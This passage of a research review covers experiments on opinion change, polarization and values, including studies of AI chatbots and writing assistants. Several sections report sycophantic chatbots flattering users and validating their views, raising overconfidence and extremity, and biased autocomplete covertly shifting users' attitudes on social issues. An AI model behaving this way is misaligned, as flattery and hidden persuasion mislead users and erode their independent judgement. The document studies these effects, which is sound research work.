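Other experiments measure how a person's chance of switching to a view depends on y, the share of their contacts who hold it. According to Starnini and colleagues, psychologists disagree about the shape of this relationship. If the chance is proportional to yᵏ, k is below 1 in some theories, which gives minorities a relatively strong influence, and above 1 in others, which favours majorities.

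The value of k can determine whether a population reaches consensus. Suppose 20% of a large, well-mixed population hold a minority view. If k is 0.5, people join the minority twice as fast as they leave it, so it grows until the two sides are equal. If k is 2, people leave four times as fast as they join, and the minority disappears. If k is 1, people join and leave at the same rate, so the minority's size changes only by chance.

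Starnini and colleagues suggest that the results conflict partly because experiments supporting a low k typically use people without strong prior opinions, whereas those supporting a high k use people who already have a view. The latter often have others contradict what participants have seen for themselves. Values seem closer to the second case, which would mean a high k and an advantage for majorities. But one analysis found it hard to distinguish a high k from a k of 1, and in Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments a single dissenter greatly weakened the majority's influence.

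### Ignoring or rejecting distant views

It is easy to explain why opposing camps last if people ignore opinions far from their own or move away from them. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, looked for both reactions at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. In their first experiment, 89 sociology students rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. They then saw an anonymous person's opinion on one issue and rated their own again. They did this seven to nine times, each time with a new person and issue.

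The further the other opinion was from their own, the more the students moved towards it. According to the researchers' equation, a student 50 points away from the other opinion moved about 10 points closer on average, and a student 80 points away moved about 17. Students moved away mainly when they already almost agreed with the other person and had little room to move closer.

In the second experiment, the researchers paired 100 students with partners in the same laboratory. In about half of the exchanges, they tried to make the partner less likeable by telling the student if the partner had refused to cooperate in a game, had sent an insulting message or studied a different subject.

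| Reaction to the partner's opinion | Ordinary partner | Less likeable partner |
|---|---|---|
| Moved closer | 34.7% | 33.0% |
| Did not change | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| Moved away | 7.4% | 8.7% |

The small increase in moving away could easily be due to chance. After the partners had also exchanged persuasive messages, 54% of the students in each condition had moved closer. However, the attempt to create dislike lowered average liking only from 60 to 57 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to someone they detest.

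When the other view was among the closest quarter, 75% of students kept their opinion, compared with about 51% at every greater distance. This also counts against a simple confidence bound, under which people ignore distant views and so should keep their opinion most often when the disagreement is large. Mäs likewise reports in *An empirical study on micro influence and macro dynamics of opinion formation* that people in an online experiment shifted in proportion to their distance from the average of others' opinions.

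### Why some people became more extreme on Twitter

In a 2018 field experiment by Bail and colleagues, however, conservatives' positions became more extreme after a Twitter bot exposed people to content from the other side of politics, as Starnini and colleagues recount.

Differences in design could explain the conflict. The Groningen students saw a number from an anonymous person they could assume was a fellow student, while the Twitter users saw posts from political opponents over a much longer period. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024) observe in *Polarization on Social Media* that studies find rejection quite consistently when the topic is closely tied to party identity, but not when it is more trivial.

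People may also seem to reject one group when they are following another. Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* that this can happen when researchers compare people with the average of everything they could have seen. Suppose someone whose opinion scores 50 has four contacts at 20 and one at 70, but pays attention only to the one at 70 and moves to 55. The contacts average 30, so the person appears to have moved away from them. A conservative on Twitter who read liberal posts and then looked for conservative replies could become more conservative in a similar way, though this is only a possibility.

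Takács and colleagues find a related flaw in earlier laboratory studies. Participants saw the views of an opposing group together with more extreme views from their own group, so either could have caused the shift.

To combine political material with experimental control, Keijzer and colleagues recruited 199 Dutch Facebook users interested in politics and showed them posts about development aid and about tax deals with multinational companies. The participants marked their opinions on a slider before and after reading. By the best estimate, people moved towards a post unless it was more than about 80% of the scale away from their own view, in which case they moved away from it. But a model in which distance made no difference predicted the answers just as well, and the researchers call the evidence that people moved away from distant posts weak.

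A second experiment, with 272 people, used posts written by participants in the first and showed each writer's party preference. Readers' opinions changed no more than those of people who had read nothing on the topic. Naming the writer's party was therefore not enough to move readers measurably away from the views in the posts, but the posts didn't move readers measurably toward those views either.

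The researchers then put the estimates from the first experiment into a simulation of 50 people. Rejection was so rare that meeting a wider range of views brought the simulated people closer together. This is some evidence against the fear that breaking up filter bubbles would drive people apart. However, the second experiment did not confirm the estimates, and the simulated views started out evenly spread, which may have made agreement too easy.

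### Conversations within and across political lines

Starnini and colleagues describe a 2024 British experiment in which people discussed immigration policy over video, in groups that were either politically mixed or like-minded. After talking in like-minded groups, people held more extreme opinions and disliked the other side more. Talking in mixed groups reduced the dislike, but that doesn't mean people's opinions on immigration converged.

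Mäs and Flache's model, in which people exchange arguments, can explain why like-minded groups become more extreme, and an earlier experiment of theirs supports it. Two camps could therefore form even if nobody moves away from an opponent's views, so laboratory experiments that find no such movement do not rule out polarization.

Starnini and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment on wealth redistribution, in which longer discussions could narrow disagreements but short texts did not. People converged more with those they felt close to, which fits bounded confidence better than the Groningen results do. Influence may therefore depend on how close people feel to each other, which a difference between two numbers measures poorly.

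Larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram changed what people saw for three months around the 2020 US presidential election. Showing people less from politically like-minded sources did not make their attitudes less polarized, and neither did showing them fewer reshared posts. Meta, which owns both platforms, was taking special measures against misinformation at the time, so the results might have differed in an ordinary period.

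### Fitting rival rules to the same data

Thompson and colleagues tested five rules for how people influence one another on 15 sets of data, some from controlled experiments. The rules were averaging, bounded confidence with a sharp limit, bounded confidence with a gradual limit, attraction that turns into rejection at a distance, and a curve that could take almost any shape. They fitted each rule to part of the data and tested how well it predicted the rest.

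They also added two things that most datasets don't record, namely which source a person paid attention to and whether the person responded at all. Adding these improved the predictions for 14 of the 15 datasets, usually by far more than changing the rule did. For more than half of the datasets, it also changed the conclusion about whether people move a constant fraction of the distance, as averaging assumes.

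People who don't respond to a message can hide how influence depends on the distance between views. If 40% of people respond, and they move halfway towards nearby views but only a quarter of the way towards distant ones, the average movements across everyone are 20% and 10% of the way. The difference shrinks from 25 percentage points to 10. Random variation in people's answers can easily hide a difference that small, so a researcher might conclude that distance doesn't matter. But if influence actually falls to zero at some distance, the population may never agree.

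In another experiment that Starnini and colleagues describe, people most often kept their opinion, less often compromised and least often copied the other person's view. Their choice depended on how confident they were compared with the other person, not on how far apart their opinions were. Thompson and colleagues note that such differences in confidence may explain apparent evidence for bounded confidence. People also answer inconsistently. In one study that gave participants the same problem twice, nearly two thirds of the error in predicting their answers came from this inconsistency, so no update rule could remove that part of the error.

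### Why a short experiment cannot reveal the endpoint

The Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people never quite give up their starting views, has unusually strong experimental support. According to a 2017 paper by Friedkin and Francesco Bullo, cited in *Countering Election Sway* (2025), it is the only model of opinion change that has been tested in a sustained series of experiments on people. Friedkin helped invent the model, so independent comparisons would be valuable. The comparison by Thompson and colleagues doesn't provide one, because all five of its rules assume that everyone responds in the same way and has no lasting attachment to a starting view.

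A single exchange can't distinguish stubbornness from slow averaging. In the earlier example, Ann, Ben and Carla started at 0, 0.4 and 1 and, with a stubbornness of 0.5, moved to 0.1, 0.425 and 0.85 in the first round. Three people with no stubbornness would move to the same views if they put more weight on their own current opinion, with Ann and Carla each giving Ben a quarter of their weight instead of half. The two cases differ only in later rounds. After three rounds, the gap between Ann and Carla is 0.67 with stubbornness and has almost stopped shrinking, while without stubbornness it is 0.42 and still shrinking.

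The Groningen experiments included a second step, in which people moved much less than in the first. Takács and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that people give others' views the same weight every time. A lasting attachment to a starting view could also produce this pattern, but so could boredom or a feeling of having already compromised enough.

Even with more rounds, an experiment can easily miss very weak influence, such as the 1% weight that was enough to bring two groups to agreement under plain averaging. In the first Groningen experiment, individual shifts varied by about 13 points around the average. To reliably detect a shift of half a point, which is 1% of a 50-point disagreement, researchers would need more than 5,000 exchanges at that distance, but the experiment had 617 at all distances combined.

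### How little of this concerns values

Researchers often deliberately avoid studying values, because strong prior commitments make influence harder to isolate. *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media* (2025) asked Americans to interpret inkblots, so that their political biases would not affect the results. Takács and colleagues chose issues that mattered to participants and had no right answer, but still measured opinions on single issues. If people hold their moral convictions more firmly than such opinions, a stranger can probably shift someone's values less than these experiments suggest.

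The first experiment by Keijzer and colleagues comes closer, because it varied the moral language of the posts. Some appealed to fairness and avoiding harm, and others to loyalty, authority and purity. People moved towards posts whose moral language suited their politics. According to the fitted model, the most right-wing readers moved away from posts that appealed to fairness and avoiding harm, even if they already agreed with the post's position. This suggests that people can reject the values behind an argument as well as its conclusion.

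The researchers asked the participants again about a week later and received 124 usable answers. The effect of the moral language had largely disappeared, but the overall shift in opinion was, if anything, larger than before. The posts may have needed time to take effect, or taking part may have prompted people to think about the topics for themselves. Every group in the first experiment read posts, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

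## Experiments on conversations with AI

Researchers can control what a chatbot argues, how much it flatters people and whether they talk to it at all. They can therefore test whether an agreeable AI pushes people further in the direction they already lean, as the models of sycophancy suggest it might.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested this with about 1,500 American adults and 30 decisions. Some decisions had a right answer, such as estimating a tax bill, and others depended on preferences, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Each participant faced ten of the decisions. For each one, they said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI for up to four minutes or went straight to their final choice. The researchers randomly varied who chatted and whether the AI had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their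 leaning.

### A flattering chatbot that brought people closer

Even without the extra instruction, the chatbot was sycophantic. It flattered people, and on average 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The extra instruction raised this share to 77%.

To measure polarization, Conlon and Schwardmann took the average choice of people who had leaned one way, such as towards giving a substantial amount, and subtracted the average choice of those who had leaned the other way. They expressed this gap in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat, to combine decisions about dollars, hours and prices. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, to 0.81. The more sycophantic one narrowed it by only 0.03, which could easily be chance. The extra sycophancy therefore reduced the chatbot's narrowing effect,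 but didn't leave people further apart than those who had no chat.

The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, although the change was statistically significant in only ten, even by a lenient standard. Only one decision, how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed comparable evidence of widening. Moral decisions, such as how to divide prize money between a winner and a loser, did not differ significantly from the rest. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

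This measure compares the averages of two groups, so it doesn't show whether a population has two camps. The averages can approach each other while people within each group scatter more widely. Careless answers can also narrow the gap, especially on yes-or-no choices, because people who would have chosen one end of a scale can only move inwards. When the researchers replaced the three yes-or-no choices with people's stated certainty, their estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.13.

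Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot brought people's views closer together because it told them things they had overlooked. Someone who leans one way has probably missed some reasons for leaning the other, so even a one-sided list of considerations can tell them something new. In decisions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. It also made people more confident in their choices, so people can become surer of themselves while they disagree less.

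In the averaging model, these people behaved roughly as if they had all given a weight of 0.21 to one AI whose position was near the middle, because 21% of the original gap disappeared and the two sides moved by almost equal amounts. But the experiment observed only one step for each decision, and a second chat might not have closed another fifth of the gap.

### Experiments in which flattery made people surer

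*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The chatbot validated one group's views on gun control and challenged another's. With a third group, it discussed gun control without special instructions. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs.

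*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while a challenging chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points. If validation affected both sides equally, two people with opposing views would end up about five points further apart on average, a small step towards polarization.

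In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. A chatbot then gave two more sequences, one at a time, and people stated a guess and their confidence in every round. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12, which fits that guess, while a disconfirming one might offer 2-8-14, which contradicts it. Other chatbots gave random even numbers or followed their default behaviour.

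| Chatbot's sequences | People who found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Batista and Griffiths argue that even a perfectly rational person would be misled if they mistook examples chosen to fit their guess for independent evidence.

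### Tasks, prompts and control groups

Part of the apparent conflict comes from the prompts. In the first experiment by Rathje and colleagues, attitudes became more extreme after people talked to a chatbot instructed to validate them. GPT-4o without such instructions had no significant effect on extremity. Neither that experiment nor Conlon and Schwardmann's found that an ordinary chatbot drove people apart, but in both, extra agreement from the chatbot pushed toward division.

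Batista and Griffiths had no group that worked without AI, so their results can't show whether the default chatbot made people worse at the puzzle than they would have been alone. People's confidence rose slightly, but this might have come from thinking about the same puzzle three times.

Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two kinds of experiment on personal conflicts by Myra Cheng and colleagues. The experiments, with more than 2,400 participants in total, compared a sycophantic AI with a critical or less sycophantic one. People who received the flattering answers were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. These experiments, too, only compare one AI with another, which, as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, doesn't show how people who consult an AI differ from those who don't.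 The critical AI may have made people humbler while the flattering one changed little.

The task also matters. In the number puzzle, the chatbot supplied examples, whereas in the 30 decisions it could mention a reason the user had missed. The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues suggests why this difference is important, since a flattering chatbot made attitudes more extreme than a disagreeable one when both supplied facts, but not when neither did. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. The facts and arguments an AI leaves out may therefore matter more than its pleasantness.

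Political identity could explain the remaining difference. Opinions on gun control are tied to party loyalty, while sharing $3 with a stranger is not, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects like gun control. Researchers could test this explanation by using the same chatbots, prompts and no-chat control for both kinds of question.

### Chats that changed moral judgements

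Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied moral judgments, which are closer to values. They recruited 53 people, mostly young adults, through the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral matters. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

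| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| AI argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Cohen's d measures such changes in standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The shift towards strictness had a d of 1.58 straight after the chat and more than 2 at follow-up, while the shift towards leniency had 0.83 and 1.05. An overall comparison with the neutral conversations, excluding two outliers, gave much smaller effects of 0.18 and 0.41. The later ratings didn't differ significantly from those straight after the chat, although the researchers describe the effects as growing over the two weeks.

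Some of the movement could also be regression to the mean. Someone who gives an unusually low rating will tend to give a higher one next time, even if nobody argues with them, and someone who gives an unusually high rating will tend to give a lower one. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because they included both high-rated and low-rated acts, so such changes would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out.

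The term "moral values" in the title is also broader than the judgements of particular acts that the researchers measured. People's views on how severely to punish those acts changed less consistently.

Still, two weeks is longer than most persuasion experiments last. Teng and colleagues cite evidence that conformity to other people usually fades within about three days, and suggest that influence from AI may last longer. Comparing different experiments can't establish this, and the Dutch Facebook users that Keijzer and colleagues studied had, if anything, moved further a week after reading other people's posts.

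### One method, several outcomes

The persuading chatbot drew people towards the middle of the scale because it was instructed to. With different instructions, an equally persuasive chatbot could produce a different outcome. Suppose six people rate an act 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, and a conversation moves each of them halfway to the rating the chatbot argues for.

| Rating the AI argues for | Ratings afterwards | Direction of change |
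|---|---|---|
| 5 for everyone | 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 | Towards consensus in the middle |
| 9 for everyone | 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7.5, 8, 8.5 | Towards consensus at one end |
| 1 or 9, whichever is nearer | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 7.5, 8, 8.5 | Towards two camps |
| 2, 5 or 8, whichever is nearest | 2, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5, 7.5, 8 | Towards three groups |

Evidence that chatbots can persuade people is therefore not enough to predict whether a society will converge. We also need to know whether the AI pushes everyone towards the same position. Even a shared direction is not enough, because if all six people moved up by one point, they would disagree as much as before.

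### Writing with a biased assistant

An autocomplete tool can shift many people's opinions in the same direction without openly arguing with them. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. People whose AI assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to say they held that opinion.

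*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) explains the designs. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote without AI help, others received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and a third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing.

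On a five-point scale, people who used autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. A list of arguments had a weaker effect. About 30% of the autocomplete users accepted none of the suggestions, but their attitudes also shifted.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while those without one did not. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift. About three quarters of those who received help thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

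Warnings may work better when the AI is openly trying to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people had a conversation of at least three exchanges with an AI that tried to change their minds. A general warning beforehand gave some protection.

The writing experiments also point to an effect missing from the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, in which an AI's edits influence readers but don't change the writer's own view. If writers also move towards the assistant's position, the model understates the total effect. The two cases differ, though, because the AI in the model edits a finished post, while autocomplete suggests words before people have decided what to say.

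### Reducing hostility between parties

Some researchers use chatbots to reduce affective polarization, the dislike between supporters of rival parties. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue that mattered to them and discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of their own party or the rival one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

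The researchers compared each kind of conversation with the most familiar kind, in which someone from the participant's own party agrees with them. Before the conversations, participants rated their own party 47.5 points warmer than the rival party on average. Conversations with a rival party supporter who agreed with them reduced this gap by 5.3 points, mainly because participants felt warmer towards the rival party. Conversations with a supporter of their own party who disagreed with them reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly because participants felt cooler towards their own party.

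People's own positions on the issues did not measurably change, but after talking to the agreeing opponent, they saw the two parties as 9.6 points less divided on the issue. At least four weeks later, nearly all the differences between the conditions had disappeared. The experiment had no group without a conversation, so it can't show how any of these chats compares with not talking about politics.

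*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi et al., 2026) found that debating an AI can shift people's views on political issues. The researchers assigned 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view, some in an essay and others with an AI that took the other side. People who defended their own view against the AI moved further towards the opposing view than people who defended it in an essay (d = 0.43). When people argued against their own view, debating the AI moved them no more than writing an essay did.

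Defending a view against the AI lowered people's support for democratic norms compared with writing an essay, but this comparison is uncertain because only 58 people wrote essays. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues chose issues that mattered to them, whereas Zhu and colleagues drew the issues from a short list. This may be one reason why only the participants in Zhu and colleagues' experiment changed their positions.

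Lower hostility could still affect later disagreement. In models where people move away from opponents' views, a divided group can reach agreement if opponents become friends. But the drop in hostility would have to last long enough for people to talk to one another, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues it had disappeared by the follow-up.

### Group statements written by AI

The best-known experiments on groups are in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* describes the procedure. Group members write down their opinions, and the AI drafts several statements meant to express what they share. The members rank the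 drafts and criticize the winning draft, and then the AI writes revised versions for them to rank again.

People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups disagreed less after using the AI, while discussion without a mediator did not reduce disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them, and that the revised statements gave minority views more than proportional weight.

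This convergence is partly a result of the system's design, which searches for agreement. One language model proposes statements and another predicts how strongly people will endorse them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. Another system, Pol.is, groups participants by their votes and shows where they disagree instead of writing one statement for everyone. People could understand their divisions better after such a process without having reduced them.

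AI can also help people prepare for a discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), discussion reduced the distance between a group's most extreme members by 0.56 points if the group had first reflected with an AI, and by 0.37 points in the control groups. Individuals changed their opinions by almost the same total amount, 0.73 and 0.79 points respectively, so how much people change is a poor guide to whether they converge. The 0.56-point reduction counts only changes after the AI-guided reflection, so it doesn't show that these groups ended up closer together than the control groups.

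*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI, so those who did take part might hold different views from the wider public. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses another obstacle, the time it takes to read and reply, by letting AI representatives deliberate for people. This would allow far more people to be included, but the representatives could reach agreement without the people they represent reconsidering anything.

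### When users talk, return and choose

Except for the group discussions, these experiments assign an AI to people who never meet. Outside the laboratory, people who use AI can influence those who don't. Suppose an AI moves half of a town by 0.2, and the townspeople then talk until they agree, with everyone having equal influence. They all end up 0.1 from where they would have been without the AI. A researcher who then compared users with non-users would find no difference and might conclude that the AI had no effect. To detect the effect, the researcher would have to compare whole towns or groups.

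Conversation can also weaken an AI's influence. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes 24 groups in South Korea, each with three senior members and one junior member who disagreed with them. In one version, an AI paraphrased the junior member's private messages and posted them for the group. The seniors discounted these messages because they seemed to come from a machine, which left the junior members feeling ignored. AI reliance, β, may therefore depend on whether people know they are reading an AI's words. Labelling those words can also reduce the influence of a person who speaks through the AI.

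The effects of talking to an AI can build up over repeated conversations or fade between them. Suppose two people start with views 1 unit apart, and a monthly chat with the same AI closes a fifth of the remaining gap. If they return fully to their original views between chats, the gap never falls below 0.8. If they drift halfway back, the gap eventually alternates between 0.83 before each chat and 0.67 after it. If they don't drift back at, all, the gap is below 0.1 after 11 chats. A single conversation has the same immediate effect in all three cases, so telling them apart requires follow-up surveys.

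In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times in one sitting whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer each time. They changed their answer in 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed, and repeated contact made their judgements more biased. This provides some evidence about AI's influence on values, but judging faces is very different from deciding what matters in life, and hundreds of consecutive trials differ from years of occasional advice.

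Random assignment also removes people's choice of AI. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and considered the sycophantic ones unbiased. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked their more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. These results are compatible because the ordinary chatbot was already agreeable, and people may want only a limited amount of flattery. People also did not particularly want to consult the AI on the decisions where it was most likely to increase the differences between them.

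But those participants chose between chatbots that differed in style, not in politics. If conservatives and progressives each chose an AI that shared their outlook, the two groups would hear different arguments, as in the model with two rival AIs. People's views could then converge in an experiment that gave everyone the same AI, even if the AIs they chose for themselves kept their views apart.

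## Surveys of how values have changed over decades

To tell whether AI is changing a society's values, we need to know how they were already changing. The main worldwide record is the World Values Survey, which has questioned representative samples of adults since 1981. Its first seven rounds ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so they show values before chatbots could have had much effect. But social media companies had already been using AI to rank posts for years, so the surveys do not show a world without AI.

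### Countries moved further apart

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers of 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part in the World Values Survey at least twice. They used the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds, such as whether divorce is justifiable and which qualities children should learn. They rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, averaged them within each country and calculated the standard deviation of the country averages in each round, which rises as countries move apart.

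*Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) found that the spread between countries' answers tended to rise for 27 of 40 survey questions, and that the overall increase was 28%. The biggest changes concerned personal freedom. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. On these questions, Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more permissive, while averages in Asia and Africa hardly moved.

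Pairs of countries show several patterns. The figures for Australia and Pakistan come from the first and last time each took part, and those for Canada and Hong Kong come from about 2000 and 2020.

| Question | One country | The other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is important in a child | Australia, 39% to 18% | Pakistan, 32% to 49% | 7 to 31 points |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia, 0.45 to 0.74 | Pakistan, 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
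| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada, 0.49 to 0.74 | Hong Kong, 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Responsibility is important in a child | Canada, 53% to 47% | Hong Kong, 19% to 52% | 34 to 5 points |

Canada and Hong Kong both became more accepting of homosexuality, but the gap between them grew because Canada changed faster. Talhelm illustrates divergence with the question about responsibility, but the two ended up much closer on that question than they began.

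The survey added countries over time, which could have increased the spread by itself. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had taken part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the spread did not change significantly after that. On the seven questions with the most divergence, most of the increase came in the first five rounds, which ended in 2008. So if later surveys show that countries have stopped moving apart, AI is not needed to explain the change.

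The values of poorer countries stayed fairly close together while those of rich countries, mainly Western ones, moved away from them, so the result doesn't look like polarization into two equal camps.

### Neighbours and disagreement at home

Jackson and Medvedev also conclude that values have converged within regions. They measured how strongly the distance between two countries predicts the difference in their values, on a scale similar to a correlation. The association rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh. The first figure comes from only 11 countries and could easily be chance, but the association also rose steadily from the third round to the seventh. This evidence is indirect, because the association could also rise if whole regions moved apart while the countries inside them stayed as different as before. Talhelm cites more direct evidence that values in European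 Union countries converged between 1992 and 2011, while diverging from those in European countries outside the EU.

Education may instead move values towards worldwide agreement. The London School of Economics (LSE, 2026) summarizes work by White and Muthukrishna that links higher education around the world with greater cultural similarity to Western countries.

Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement among citizens grew in some countries and shrank in others, with no general trend. Countries whose citizens agreed more with one another tended to differ more from the rest of the world. This was true of Sweden and Norway, where most people accept divorce and abortion, and of China and Ghana, where people agree on different values.

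Disagreement also depends on the subject. *Modernization and Ideological Polarization on a Global Scale* (Rigoli, 2025) compared the spread of answers within countries. Poor countries were more divided over economics, gender equality and immigration, while rich countries were more divided over abortion, divorce, homosexuality and suicide, on which most people in poor countries take the conservative side. Rigoli calls this spread polarization but measures it by standard deviation, which doesn't show whether people form two camps.

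### Economic security as a cause

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart offered the best-known explanation of these changes. He argues in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values* (2007) that people who grow up unsure of surviving prioritize economic and physical security, while those who can take survival for granted care more about autonomy, self-expression and quality of life. As a country grows richer and safer, each new generation should therefore hold somewhat different values from the last. In surveys of six West European countries around 1970, Inglehart found that people who put security first outnumbered those who put self-expression first by 12 to 1 among those aged 65 or older, and by much less among younger generations.

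Inglehart and Welzel (2010) add in *Changing Mass Priorities* that some of these attitudes are as stable in a society as standard social indicators. *Cultures and Persons* describes Christian Welzel's finding that support for individual freedom rose in almost all the nations studied, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Across 49 nations, wealth and these values each predicted later growth in the other. If each influences the other, a country's early advantage in either could reinforce itself.

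Societies' values can change in the same direction without converging. *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (Inglehart and Baker, 2000) found massive change across 65 societies but also lasting differences between cultural traditions. According to Talhelm, Inglehart expected societies to move along parallel paths and doubted that a uniform world culture would emerge in the foreseeable future. In *After Postmaterialism*, Inglehart also insists that the trend is not inevitable, because it depends on rising security.

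Talhelm suggests that wealth sometimes allows people to act on values they already had. The main new evidence comes from China, where regions that traditionally grew rice tend to be more collectivistic than those that grew wheat. Between 1982 and 2020, the correlation between rice farming and an index of collectivism rose from 0.18 to 0.38, even though the rice regions' economies grew slightly faster. But with only about 30 provinces, an increase of this size could be due to chance. The index measures behaviour, such as living with three generations in one household, which people may do for reasons other than their values.

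### How many adults change their minds

Surveys that question new people each time can't show whether individuals have changed. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used the General Social Survey's repeated interviews with the same people from 2006 to 2014. Vaisey and Kiley later found mostly settled dispositions in the same data. The 2020 study gives a better idea of how few people change.

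One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If they all had settled views and had answered inconsistently, about half, or 129, should have kept their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change.

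Lasting change affected less than 1% of people on most questions and no more than 5% on any question. Forty percent of the questions showed no sign of it. On some, such as whether most people can be trusted, only people aged 30 or younger showed signs of it.

Such small changes can still matter over decades. If 1% of adults changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move by 20 percentage points in forty years. The test would also fail to detect a shift that moved everyone equally, because it measures only changes in people's positions relative to one another.

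### How new generations change a society

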